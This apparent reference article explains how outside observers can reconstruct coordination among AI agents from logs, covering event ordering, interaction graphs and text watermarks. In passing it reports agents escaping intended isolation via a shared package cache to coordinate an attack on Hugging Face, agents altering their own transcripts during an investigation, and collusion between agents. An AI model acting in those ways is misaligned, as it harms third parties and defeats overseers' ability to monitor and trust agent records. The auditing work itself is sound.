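# Explaining Coordination among AI Agents from Their Messages and Logged Events

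## Coordination, interaction traces and what an observer can claim

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions over several steps, such as sending messages, calling tools like a search engine, and reading and writing files. Developers often run several agents on one job. One agent may split up the work, others gather the pieces, and another reviews the result before it goes out. Explaining their coordination means describing how their actions came to fit together or failed to, which agents acted on whose output, and how that affected the result.

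The people who want such an explanation are often outside the system. A customer who uses another firm's agents sees the messages and files they return. An auditor receives exported logs. The operator of a code repository, or of a public wiki such as the one at the centre of a 2026 investigation, sees requests from someone else's agents. An incident investigator may start with little more than that operator's records. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* that most research on reading agents' records helps developers debug their own systems and does much less for regulators, end users and companies that deploy agents.

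These outsiders have an interaction trace, which is a record of the events among a group of agents. An event is one recorded act, such as sending a message, calling a tool, or reading or writing a file. The trace leaves out the agents' prompts, including the standing instructions each agent works under. It also leaves out their internal reasoning, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts and which outsiders normally do not see. A message from one agent to another still counts as an event, even though its text ends up in the receiver's prompt.

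### A log of four agents

The record below is invented. A user puts a question to agent A, which calls on three others, B, C and D.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A user asks A for the percentage change in output from 2024 to 2025. |
| 2 | A asks B for the 2024 figure. |
| 3 | A asks C for the 2025 figure. |
| 4 | B replies "421". |
| 5 | C writes "437" to a shared file. |
| 6 | A reads the file. |
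| 7 | A sends D "421 to 437 is 3.8%, check". |
| 8 | D replies "correct". |
| 9 | A submits 3.8%. |

The correct 2024 figure is 412, so the correct answer is (437 − 412) / 412, or 6.1%. The log contains neither the correct figure nor the correct answer, so an observer with only the nine events would see orderly work and no sign of an error.

Once the observer learns the true figure, they might infer that B swapped two digits, A based its work on the wrong number, and D approved the result without looking into it. This explanation may well be right, but it combines several claims, and the log supports some of them much better than others.

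### Why explaining each agent is not enough

Most methods for explaining AI address a single prediction. For example, a classifier labels a job advertisement as an IT job or not, and a method such as SHAP or LIME scores each word by how much it pushed the prediction towards either label. Explaining an agent's behaviour means explaining a sequence of actions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents this sequence as a trajectory, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is what it then observes. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory. The natural questions are why the agent chose a particular tool, or why it carried a wrong value forward and never recovered.

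Chaduvula and colleagues tried both kinds of explanation. On job advertisements, the word scores stayed stable when the researchers perturbed the data, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for the simpler of two classifiers. For agents, they had a language model read the records of runs on 50 airline customer-service tasks and mark which of six kinds of fault each contained. It marked the agent as having lost track of the task's state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. A SHAP analysis of the same marks ranked the kinds of fault by how well they predicted failure across all the runs, but it could not show what had gone wrong in any particular run. The sample is small and the paper's counts are slightly inconsistent (the percentages imply 31 successes, while its table of runs gives 28), so the contrast between the two methods is more reliable than the exact figures.

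Careful analysis of individual trajectories is not enough to explain what a group does. In the log, C supplied the right figure, and A calculated the correct percentage from the numbers it had. On one reading of the request, D had only to confirm that a rise from 421 to 437 is 3.8%, which it is. Only B made a mistake, and an account of B alone would stop at event 4, before the mistake mattered to anyone. The failure came from how the four agents' work fitted together. The process had only one check, and the request for it did not make clear whether D should look up the figures again.

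Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors that would be acceptable in isolation can compound in a network of agents, and that a group can develop capabilities or goals that nobody could attribute to any one member. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls the spread of one agent's error through connected agents cascading failure, and argues that single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict such failures.

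### Coordination, cooperation, collusion and similarity

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", and most of this work starts from that definition. It implies that there is nothing to coordinate when no activity depends on another. The survey pairs common dependencies with ways of managing them. If several activities need the same scarce resource, a queue or a round of bidding can allocate it. If two activities have to happen at the same time, they need to be scheduled. One activity may need another's product before it can start, or a task may have to be divided into subtasks. The four-agent log has both of these last dependencies, because A divides the question into two look-ups and cannot calculate until it has both figures.

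This definition is broad enough to cover a pipeline in which a programmer fixed every hand-over in advance. A narrower definition is more useful for explaining what agents did. In this sense, coordination is agents adjusting their actions to one another in a way that manages dependencies between their activities. The agents need not intend this result, or even know that the others exist.

Malone and Crowston note that cooperation usually implies shared goals, while competition implies that one party's gain is another's loss. Rivals can coordinate too, as bidders in an auction do. Collusion is cooperation that somebody has reason not to want. Hammond and colleagues place it in competitive settings such as markets and distinguish it from failures to cooperate, which they call miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. Collusion does not require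 messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, through secret meetings or agreements, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves.

Some definitions of collusion are stricter, and real cases fit them badly. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses one that requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and a victim agent that is left worse off. In July 2026, agents in test environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a package cache they all shared and turned part of it into a message board. Independent investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper notes that the episode left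 no agent worse off and none obviously better off. Hugging Face was wronged, but it is not an agent. Whether the episode counts as collusion therefore depends on the definition, and more log entries would not settle the question.

Of the relations between agents, similarity of behaviour is the easiest for an observer to mistake for coordination. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a store for notes. The prompt presented the store as the agent's own and didn't mention other agents, but all four shared it. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation and needed the other's number to finish. The other two had separate problems about number sequences, and in one run both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". The later entry replaced the earlier one, so when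 the first agent read its note back, it received the other's answer. Both agents ran the same model on nearly the same question, which is enough to explain why they chose the same name.

Such collisions can account for most of the reads between agents in a data set. With a small model, gpt-5-nano, and a different wording of the task, 17 of 50 runs contained at least one read of another agent's entry. In 61 of the 76 reads, the reader had earlier written under the same name, and only 2 of the 17 runs contained any other kind of read. The two partners did not both reach the right answer in any of the 50 runs.

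### Three levels of access

How much an observer can explain depends on what they can access. With record-only access, the observer has only the interaction trace. With replay access, the observer can also rerun the system with a message, agent or condition changed, but still cannot see inside it. In the four-agent log, for example, the observer could make B reply 412 and see what A submits. With internal access, the observer has the trace and can also see prompts, chains of thought, the system's architecture or the model's activations. An observer may have internal access without replay access, for instance when a company hands over saved prompts for a model it has since withdrawn.

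Published papers use "trace" and "log" for records at any of these levels. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. The log contents they look for include prompts and responses, permissions, and any reasoning that the agent exposes. They also distinguish between capturing events with instruments inside the agent's own software and intercepting them at an outer boundary, such as a tool or a network gateway. A platform operator who does not run the agents can capture events only at the boundary.

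A method that works "from traces" may need far more than an outsider has. Vineis and colleagues present theirs as relying solely on execution traces, but the observations it accepts include the agent's own "reflections", which it treats as internal evidence. Of the 548 traces in their evaluation, 116 come from a public collection called TRAIL and consist mainly of internal reasoning. The judge that Chaduvula and colleagues used also read intermediate states along with the actions. It is not known how well either method would work on a record of interactions alone. The difference mattered in the shared-store experiment, which two researchers built independently. One set of logs kept each agent's reasoning and the other kept only its actions, so Abrahamsson and colleagues could search the reasoning for mentions of other agents only in the first set.

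### Four kinds of claim

Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish three claims: that an agent accessed another's output, that the output changed what the agent did, and that its author wrote it to be read. This reference splits the second claim in two, because an agent can respond to a message without the final result changing. It orders the resulting four claims below from the one a trace shows most directly to the one it shows least directly. A later claim does not always imply an earlier one. For example, D's reply may depend on B's figure even though no message passed between B and D.

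A contact claim is a claim that one agent received or read another's output, such as "A read C's figure." It requires a logged read or receipt and some assurance that the content was still the other agent's at that moment. Events 5 and 6 supply the logged read, and the claim holds if nobody altered the file between them. A sent message is weaker evidence of contact. Event 4 shows that B replied, but an observer must use the reappearance of 421 in event 7 to infer that A took in the reply.

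"A gave D the figure 421 because B had replied 421" is a dependence claim, meaning that one agent's behaviour varied with another's beyond what shared causes explain. Contact alone does not establish dependence. For example, the agent that received the wrong answer under "eighth_term" noted that the value was incorrect and submitted its own. To support a dependence claim, an observer needs cases in which B replied differently and a way to rule out shared causes, such as the same model, prompt or source document. A single log contains only one reply from B, so there is nothing to compare it with. The repeated 421 is still good circumstantial evidence, because two agents seldom make the same mistake independently. It would be much weaker evidence if A and B had both consulted a table that misprinted 412 as 421.

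An effect claim is a claim that the outcome would have differed without a given agent, message or channel. Based on the arithmetic, the user would likely have received 6.1% without B's wrong reply, though only a rerun would test this. D's effect is harder to judge because, although D's approval came just before the submission, A might have submitted 3.8% anyway. Abrahamsson and colleagues tested the effect of their shared store by giving each agent a private store with an identical interface and changing nothing else. For the model gpt-6-astra, the runs in which both partners reached the right answer fell from 49 of 50 to none in one implementation and from 47 of 50 to none in the other. This is unusually clean evidence of an effect, and obtaining it required replay access.

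The log doesn't establish that the four agents were working together to give the user an accurate answer, though most readers will also assume this. That assumption is a purpose claim, meaning a claim that agents acted in order to reach a joint aim. The trace is consistent with it, but equally consistent with B, C and D each answering whatever request arrives, unaware that there is a user. *DIG to Heal* (2026) represents a group's activity as an interaction graph of agents and events, and characterises cooperative behaviour by its observable structure, leaving aside the agents' internals. That may be enough to diagnose faults, but it can't establish what the agents were trying to do.

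Better access does not settle the matter either. In the shared-store experiment, gpt-6-astra's paired agents wrote to the store in all 50 runs whether it was shared or private, which Abrahamsson and colleagues treat as evidence against the idea that the agents wrote for a reader. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompts were identical, so an agent that hoped for a reader would have written just as often in both conditions. The researchers leave the question open until somebody varies what the writer can know about its readers. The recorded reasoning is more suggestive, since only 21 of the 381 paired agents that read another agent's entry mentioned another party.

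Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, raise the same difficulty about the Hugging Face attack, where some agents seemed to give up their own chances of success to benefit the group. These agents might have valued the group's success for its own sake, or helped similar agents only because they shared the same goals. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right. An experiment could test this by pairing an agent with a copy whose reward is opposed to its own. The agent should keep cooperating if it cares about its group and stop if it was only pursuing shared goals.

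## Collecting the record and ordering the events

An observer can test any of the four kinds of claim only against recorded events. These events often sit in several logs, each with its own format, clock and names for the agents. To combine them into one record, the observer chooses sources, puts every event into a common format, works out which names belong to the same running agent, matches reads to earlier writes, orders the events and marks the gaps. Errors in early steps affect the later ones. For example, if the observer mistakes two agents for one, a file passed between them will look like one agent rereading its own notes.

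### Choosing the sources

Interactions between agents leave several kinds of records. The message channel records each message's sender, addressee and text, but usually not whether the addressee read it. Tool call records show what an agent asked a tool to do and what the tool returned. File and memory logs show reads and writes, but often not the text that was read or written. The operator of a website or code repository also has server logs, which identify visitors by account or network address, so many agents may appear as one visitor.

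Wang and colleagues classify logging systems by where they capture events: across a whole run, at individual calls to models and tools, or in the communication between agents. Communication is the natural place to start when studying coordination. But in the four-agent log, C's contribution reached A through a file, so messages alone would leave it out. File logs only partly solve this problem, because an agent can also open a file with a shell command, which a program that looks only for file reads will miss.

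A second source is useful even if it only covers events already recorded in the first. Comparing a sender's log with the channel's log, for example, reveals lost records and clocks that disagree.

### One format for every event

Each event becomes one row with the same seven fields. Event 6 of the four-agent log, in which A reads the shared file, would look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Event 6 |
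|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A label that no other event has | 6 |
| Time | The timestamp, and whose clock produced it | Blank |
| Actor | The running agent that acted | A |
| Recipients | The agents or people it addressed | None |
| Content | The text sent, read or written | Blank, unless the log kept what the read returned |
| Resource | The file, channel or tool involved | The shared file |
| Parent event | The event that directly triggered this one | Blank |

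Three of the seven fields are blank, and any values inferred for them should go in separate columns, with the reason for each inference. If an analyst who was sure that A read "437" typed it into the content field, a colleague would later take it for something the log contained. Every row should also point to its place in the original log so that a reader can check it.

Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure may not have the same meaning. A "read" in one log might mean that a program opened a file, and in another that the file's text reached the model. Duplicates also need attention, because some tools export the whole history each time, which would make an agent appear to send the same message repeatedly.

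### Which names belong to the same agent

A name in a log can stand for a role, a program or one running agent. Ten copies of a program may all log as "researcher". One agent may appear under several names because it restarted in a new session or uses one account for chat and another for files. If an analyst counts one agent as two, the analysis will include contact that never took place. It will miss any contact between two agents that are counted as one.

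A shared instance identifier, a credential that only one agent held, or a logged handover from one session to the next is good evidence that two names belong to one agent. Similar wording is poor evidence, because agents that run the same model on similar tasks write alike. In the shared-store experiment, for example, two agents both chose "eighth_term". If the evidence is inconclusive, it is safer to keep the names separate, repeat the later analysis with them merged, and report any finding that changes.

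### What OpenTelemetry's conventions record

Much of this work would be easier if agents logged their activity in a standard way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets formats for recording what software does, is drafting such a standard. The standard's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a link to the parent operation that triggered it. An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies what a span should contain when software creates or invokes an agent. The type of operation is always required, but the agent's name, version and conversation identifier are required only when they are available, and the agent's own identifier only "if applicable".

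OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make message text, agent instructions, search queries and retrieved documents opt-in, so logging software leaves them out unless somebody switches them on. Even then, the software may filter or shorten the messages, and the entry for a retrieved document need contain only an identifier and a relevance score. With the default settings, a log of the four agents might show that A invoked B, C and D and how long each took, but not the figure 421.

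The April version also has no operation for one agent messaging another or for reading or writing a file. C's write to the shared file would appear, if at all, as a tool execution. The span for invoking an agent describes the called agent but has no field for the caller, so an analyst has to work out the caller from the parent span.

One opt-in field would be very useful for contact claims because it holds the messages given to the model, in the order the model received them. An entry there with B's "421" would settle whether A took in the reply. But the field can also contain A's instructions, so an operator who wants to keep prompts private has a reason to withhold it. Earlier versions of the conventions recorded each message as a separate event. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, the project stopped doing this because long conversations produced many small events that were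 hard to search and connect. The change makes sense for debugging, but an outside observer probably loses the separate time of each message.

TinyFish, another software company, points out that the fields for an agent's identity record which software ran. They don't record who authorised the agent to act or under what constraints, which an auditor also wants to know. The standard may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release.

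### Matching reads to earlier writes

When agents communicate through files or a shared memory, the log has no message to connect them. The observer has to work out which write supplied the text that a later read returned. If each write replaces the whole file, a write is a possible source for a read unless the read came first or another write definitely fell between the two. If several writes remain possible, the observer may be able to match the read to one of them. A version number or a fingerprint of the text is best for this, and a distinctive phrase is often good enough. If the log kept none of these, the observer has only the file's path and the order of events, and should list every candidate. Files that agents append to are harder to trace because one read can return text from several writers.

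Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, do this matching on a large scale. Transect is a software package from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs for analysing long agent runs. They examine a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 carried out a machine learning research project and wrote it up as a paper. The agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and they generated 89% of the run's 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

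Each session in the run was logged separately. A program that makes no calls to a language model linked each recorded file access to earlier writes by other sessions. It kept the path, the writer, the reader, the type of evidence and the position in the source log. This produced 922 access records across 131 sessions. About two-thirds concerned the folder that held the paper, and 102 concerned the draft of its experiments section. The researchers had full transcripts, but an observer with record-only access could make the same links, provided that the trace includes file paths and session identifiers.

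Only 346 of the 922 records link one delegated sub-agent to another. In the rest, at least one side was another kind of session, such as a task started by a scheduler, the system's main context or its chat context for the human operator. It is debatable whether a file passed between the main and chat contexts went from one agent to another, so 346 is a safer count of contact between distinct agents than 922.

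A record shows that one session opened a file that another had written. In its diagram of the exchanges, Transect connects the read to that writer's latest preceding write. A third session might have replaced the text in between, so Pilditch and colleagues suggest that future logs include file versions and what each read returned. They also say that a session may not have used what it opened. In one case, a sub-agent was told to deal with nine findings from a review and then opened the review. Its later edits would be needed to tell which findings it had dealt with. The links between sessions are also incomplete because they leave out some shell commands and direct messages.

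### Putting the events in order

Sorting events by timestamp works within one log, but not always across machines, because their clocks can differ. Suppose one agent's write to a file is stamped 10:00:05, another agent's read is stamped 10:00:03, and the two clocks may differ by up to 4 seconds. The read appears to come 2 seconds before the write, but it could have happened anywhere from 6 seconds before it to 2 seconds after it, so we can't tell from the timestamps which came first.

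If the read returned the first agent's text, and the reader could not have got that text from an earlier version, then the write came first. In that case, the writer's clock must have been between 2 and 4 seconds ahead of the reader's. The observer can use that correction for other events in the two logs, at least for those close in time to this write and read.

Leslie Lamport set out the general method in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). His happens-before relation, written a → b, needs no clock at all. It holds in three cases:

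1. a and b occur in the same process, and a comes first.
2. a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
3. There is some event c such that a → c and c → b.

Lamport calls two events a and b concurrent if neither a → b nor b → a, meaning that no chain of steps and messages leads from one to the other. Concurrent events need not have happened at the same moment. When agents share files, a write can be treated as sending a message, and the read that returned its text as receiving it. An observer can use the relation to work out which events could have influenced which, but not whether they did. The relation covers only recorded channels, so a hidden channel could connect two events that look concurrent.

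Suppose the four-agent log lost its event numbers. A's own events keep their order, C's write comes between A's request to C and A's read, and B's reply comes after A's request to B and before A uses 421 in event 7. If A also waited for D's reply before submitting, four sequences fit, with B's reply arriving anywhere from before A wrote to C to just after A read the file. If A sent its requests to B and C in the same step, as many agents can, the order of those requests is also unknown, and nine sequences fit. The explanation of the wrong answer is the same for all of these sequences, but it depends on the assumption that A waited for D. The log has no event in which A receives D's reply, and if A submitted before the reply arrived, D's approval had no effect on the answer.

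A system's builder can make events easier to order by attaching counters to messages, as Lamport also proposed. Each process raises its counter with every event, and when it receives a message, it moves its counter past the number in the message. If a → b, then a has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that a → b, because concurrent events can also have different numbers. An observer who has only the finished log can still derive happens-before from the matched messages and reads.

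Diagrams of agent activity often imply more about timing than their data support. Transect's main timeline gives each model output one position, in the order of the processed transcript. Pilditch and colleagues warn that these positions don't establish how much time passed, the exact order of events across agents, or whether agents worked at the same time. The processing may place a sub-agent's activity after the event that launched it, regardless of when the activity occurred. The same caution applies to their diagram of file exchanges, which follows the order of the source logs. The join between reads and "earlier" writes also appears to depend on that order, so some of the 922 records may connect a read to a write that came after it, an error that file versions would reveal.

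### Marking the gaps

Missing events harm an account of coordination more than a count of events, because the account depends on complete chains. One chain in the four-agent log has five events: A asks B for a figure, B replies, A passes the figure to D, D approves, and A submits. If each event independently has a 10% chance of going missing, the chance of having all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For a ten-event chain, the chance of having every event is 35%.

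Real losses are seldom independent. A logger that crashes loses everything for a while, and a program that can't read shell commands misses all of them. Suppose the average loss is still 10%, but each chain is either recorded in full or lost entirely. Then 90% of chains are complete, which is more than if losses were independent, but the rest leave no partial records to show that they existed.

Losing part of a chain can also lead the observer to trace a figure to the wrong agent. If B's reply in event 4 were missing, 421 would first appear in A's message to D, and A would seem to have made it up. Before concluding that a figure came from the first agent seen with it, the observer should look for signs of missing events. These include a jump in sequence numbers, a parent identifier that matches no event, a reply without a request, and a read that returned text with no recorded write.

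Two overlapping logs give a rough estimate of how many messages are missing from both. Suppose the sender's log contains 90 messages, the receiver's contains 80, and 72 are in both. The sender's log recorded 72 of the receiver's 80 messages, or 90%. If it recorded the same share of all messages, there were about 100 in total. The two logs together contain 98, so about 2 are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the logs lose messages independently, and it will be too low if one outage affected both.

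The record should also distinguish between the reasons an entry may be blank. The system may never have logged that kind of event, the operator may have removed the content, or the software may have cut a long message short. Pilditch and colleagues similarly distinguish a missing token count from a recorded zero, and write that an absent record "does not establish that the event did not occur".

### Protecting the record

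An agent that can write to its own log can change it by mistake, while tidying up files, or to hide something. In the 2026 wiki investigation, covered in a later section, investigators had to work with transcripts that the agents under investigation had altered. The simplest protection is to log at a point the agents can't reach, such as a network gateway or a storage service for which they have no password. However, a gateway's log may not show which agent inside a system sent a request. Logs from inside the system supply that detail, and comparing them with the gateway's copy shows whether somebody has changed them.

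Tamper-evident storage makes later changes visible. A common method uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. For each event eᵢ the system stores hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), where H is the hash function, so each fingerprint depends on its own event and all the events before it. If somebody edits event 4, its stored fingerprint and every later one stop matching the recomputed values. But a person who controls the whole store could replace all the fingerprints with recomputed ones, or drop the last few events. To make such changes detectable, the system has to send its latest fingerprint at regular intervals to somebody who doesn't control the log. Even then, the method can't recover an event that nobody logged or correct an entry that was false when it was recorded.

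### Attribution signals inside the text

Sometimes the logs are gone and only a finished document remains. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose putting a hidden signature into the text as agents write it. A language model picks each token from a list of scored options. Their software shuffles the vocabulary based on the agent's secret key and the previous token, slightly adjusts the scores in a pattern that also depends on the key, and then undoes the shuffle. Readers don't notice the signature, but an auditor with a list of the keys can later test how well each stretch of text fits each key. Where the best-fitting key changes, one agent's writing probably ends and another's begins.

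In groups of four to six agents, all running a small Llama model, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Two commercial language models guessing from the text alone stayed below 33%. Older watermarking schemes reached 74–84% once the researchers gave every agent its own key, so most of the gain seems to come from the separate keys, and the new design adds a few points. Nian and colleagues also stripped the agents' names from records of failed runs and asked a model which agent was at fault. With the most accurate of three ways of asking, the model was right 54% of the time with the names, 4% without them and 24% once the signatures had restored some of them.

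Rewriting the text weakens the signal. Translating it into French and back lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. In these tests the auditor already knew where each segment began and ended, so losses in practice may be larger. The researchers didn't test deliberate removal or forgery of the signal.

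Whoever runs the agents also has to install the method before the agents write anything and give the auditor the keys, so it can't help with text from a stranger's agents. It recovers the order of the agents' passages in the document, which may differ from the order in which the agents exchanged messages. It wouldn't help with the four-agent log, because the auditor's software processes 64 tokens at a time and the answer, "3.8%", is only a few tokens long. Even if the answer were long enough to carry a signature, the signature would be A's, although the mistake came from B.

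## Reconstructing who acted on whose output

Once the events are in one ordered record, an observer can join them into an interaction graph, which links each agent's activity to the events it produced and the events it acted on. A path through the graph shows how a figure could have passed from one agent to another and into the final answer. *DIG to Heal* builds such a graph, the Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG), for groups of general-purpose agents with no predefined roles or fixed workflow. These groups don't specify in advance which agents should communicate, so an observer has to infer the structure from the trace.

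### Nodes, edges and labels

DIG has two kinds of node. An activation node represents one stretch of work by one agent, with a start and an end time. An event node represents one event, with the times when an agent generated it and when each recipient got it. An agent that works three times in a run has three activation nodes. If it had only one, a reader of the graph could wrongly infer that something the agent learned at the end had shaped what it sent at the start.

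Every edge joins an activation to an event. A generation edge runs from an activation to an event that the agent generated during it. A delivery edge runs from an event to the activation it triggered. Incoming events wait in the agent's buffer, which works like an inbox, and the agent decides what to do with each of them. That decision gives the delivery edge one of four labels:

- Consume: the agent acts on the event and generates something in response.
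- Delay: the agent leaves the event in its buffer for later.
- Reroute: the agent forwards the event to another agent.
- Discard: the agent drops the event.

Delayed edges, discarded edges, and the first leg of a rerouted event don't advance the work. Removing them makes the graph smaller and easier to read.

Most logs don't contain these labels. DIG's experiments had them because the prompt made agents declare one of the four actions for every pending event. Without those declarations, an observer would have to infer the labels from timing and content, and a delay is especially hard to spot because it produces no event. Even a declared label is only the agent's own report. The prompt required agents to generate something whenever they consumed an event, so "consume" shows that some output followed, but not that the output drew on the event.

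### The graph of the four-agent log

The four-agent log gives a graph with six activations, eight events and 14 edges. Each row below lists one activation, the events that led into it and the events that came out of it.

| Activation | Events in | Events out |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1 (the user's question) | 2, 3 (requests to B and C) |
| B | 2 | 4 ("421") |
| C | 3 | 5 ("437", written to the file) |
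| A, second | 4, and 5 through the read in event 6 | 7 (request to D) |
| D | 7 | 8 ("correct") |
| A, third | 8 | 9 (submits 3.8%) |

If an analyst builds the graph from messages alone, leaving out events 5 and 6, A's request still reaches C but nothing comes back. C appears to have ignored its task, and the 437 in A's message to D has no source. Adding C's write and A's read restores the link from C to A. This departs slightly from DIG's definition, because a file write doesn't trigger an activation the way a message does. The write becomes the event node, and the logged read is treated as its delivery, provided the observer has matched the read to C's write.

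The log supports some of the seven delivery edges better than others. It records a read only for the edge from C's write to A. For events 1, 2, 3 and 7, the recipient's next act answers the message, which is good evidence that it arrived. The reappearance of 421 in event 7 supports the edge from B's reply. Only the order of events supports the edge from D's approval to A's submission. An observer should draw inferred edges differently from recorded ones.

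The graph also omits A's memory. By assumption, all influence in DIG passes along its edges, but no edge connects two activations of the same agent. The only path from B's 421 to the submitted answer therefore runs through D, which replied only "correct" and gave no figure. But A had calculated 3.8% before it contacted D and presumably remembered the result. If the observer removed the doubtful edge from D's approval to A, B's figure would seem unconnected to the answer. Adding an edge from each activation to the same agent's next one, whenever the agent may keep memory between them, would fix this. Lamport's happens-before relation links events in one process in the same way.

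### Faults that show in the structure

*DIG to Heal* defines seven patterns that a program can find without reading any message. It treats early termination, missing termination, orphaned events and deadlock as failures, and the other three as warnings.

| Pattern | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| Early termination | An agent submits while some event still awaits action and has no path to the submission |
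| Missing termination | No work remains, but nobody submits within a set time |
| Orphaned event | An event has no recipient for longer than a set time |
| Deadlock | Work remains, but no agent becomes active within a set time |
| Excessive rerouting | Agents keep forwarding an event and nobody consumes it |
| Cross-lineage aggregation | One activation receives events that don't descend from any common activation |
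| Repeated work | Several activations consume the same event, and none of them generates more events than it took in |

Several patterns depend on a "reasonable" time or number of attempts, which the observer has to choose. A program with a five-minute limit would mistakenly classify an agent that waits ten minutes for a slow tool as deadlocked.

Leaving a channel out of the graph can make a program report faults that didn't happen. In the messages-only graph of the four-agent log, nothing follows A's request to C, so a program would probably report early termination, although A had C's figure before it submitted. The full graph contains none of the seven patterns, even though the answer is wrong.

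The repeated-work warning can also flag good practice. If A had sent its request for the 2024 figure to both B and D, the two replies could have exposed the mistake. But DIG would have flagged the second look-up as repeated work, because duplicated work has the same structure whether it is wasteful or a deliberate check.

### What a graph without content can answer

*DIG to Heal* supports its approach with a theorem. Let T be a trace, Ψ(T) its graph, and Φ a question about traces, with Φ(T) the answer for trace T. Suppose that Φ has the same answer for any two traces whose graphs have the same structure and labels. Then some function I gives the answer from the graph alone:

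Φ(T) = I(Ψ(T)) for every trace T.

In the proof, the question is answered for a given graph by picking any trace that produces the graph and giving that trace's answer. The choice of trace doesn't matter, because all such traces are assumed to have the same answer. The proof is correct, but this assumption limits the theorem to questions that the graph already settles, and the theorem doesn't help anyone find out which questions those are.

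The paper describes the assumption as equivalent to depending only on observable interactions, but the four-agent log shows that it is narrower than that. A second, hypothetical log could have B reply "412", A ask D to check that 412 to 437 is 6.1%, D reply "correct" and A submit 6.1%. The same agents exchange the same kinds of event in the same order, so the two logs have the same graph, but only one of the answers is right. The theorem therefore covers "Could C's output have reached A before A wrote to D?" but not "Did the group answer correctly?", even though B's reply is observable in both logs.

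An observer could keep message text in the graph, and formally DIG's event nodes do include it. The two logs would then have different graphs, but the observer would still need an outside source for the 2024 figure to tell whether 421 or 412 was wrong.

### Explaining a fault and repairing it

The experiments in *DIG to Heal* test the graph as part of a system that also repairs faults while the agents are running. The system holds back each new event and checks the graph for the seven patterns. If it finds one, it adds a note to the event, redirects it or creates a new event. For example, when an agent submits too early, the system returns the submission with a note about the unresolved events.

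The agents worked on two artificial tasks. In one, they could split a load into parts, process the parts in any order and merge the results. In the other, each stage had to wait for the stage before it. Teams had four or six agents. Either every agent could process a load of 1,000, or the agents had unequal capacities, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The error score was the share of the load missing from the answer plus any excess over the target. There were ten settings, each with ten runs with repair and ten without. These four settings, all from the task without stages, show the range of results:

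| Team | Load | Mean error without repair (standard deviation) | Mean error with repair (standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, equal | 6,000 | 0.100 (0.249) | 0.017 (0.050) | 0.271 |
| Four agents, equal | 8,000 | 0.688 (0.084) | 0.588 (0.138) | 0.037 |
| Four agents, unequal | 2,222 | 0.735 (0.266) | 0.533 (0.357) | 0.038 |
| Six agents, equal | 12,000 | 0.850 (0.033) | 0.775 (0.065) | 0.004 |

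The fall from 0.100 to 0.017 is the largest in relative terms, at 83%, but is not statistically significant. The standard deviation without repair is two and a half times the mean, so one or two bad runs out of ten probably account for most of the average. The other three rows are the only settings in which the fall was significant. In all three, the load was twice the team's combined capacity, and the mean error stayed above 0.5 even with repair. Only the result for six agents and a load of 12,000 would remain significant after a standard correction for ten tests.

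Repair also raised the number of detected failures, for example from 2.6 to 9.1 per run for four equal agents with a load of 8,000. The increase was significant in seven of the ten settings. The paper interprets this as better visibility of failures, but also notes that repair keeps agents working when they would otherwise have stopped. More faults can occur in a longer run, so the higher count doesn't show that the graph detects faults better.

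For comparison, the researchers had a language model judge check for the same faults at regular intervals. They report that some of its interventions came too late or made performance worse, but they support this only with diagrams of runs and give no table of error scores for the judge. The prompt also told the judge to rely on structure alone, which removed a language model's main advantage here, its ability to read the messages.

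An observer with a finished trace can build the graph but can't use the repair step, which needs control over message delivery. The error scores are weak evidence of how well the graph explains a run. Agents may ignore a note based on a correct diagnosis, and a note may help for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, perhaps because any interruption makes an agent look again before submitting. Runs with notes at random moments would help separate these effects. Testing the diagnoses themselves would require comparing them with faults that people had identified independently. The paper reports neither test.

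### Labelling events by what they do to a claim

DIG's labels describe how an agent handled a message but not whether it agreed. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) uses labels that reflect more of the content. Its basic unit is a claim, meaning any proposed solution, criticism or intermediate result. An agent can delegate a subtask, revise or contradict a claim, or merge several claims into one. Each claim's record lists the earlier claims it builds on, and all claims that descend from the same starting claim form a cascade.

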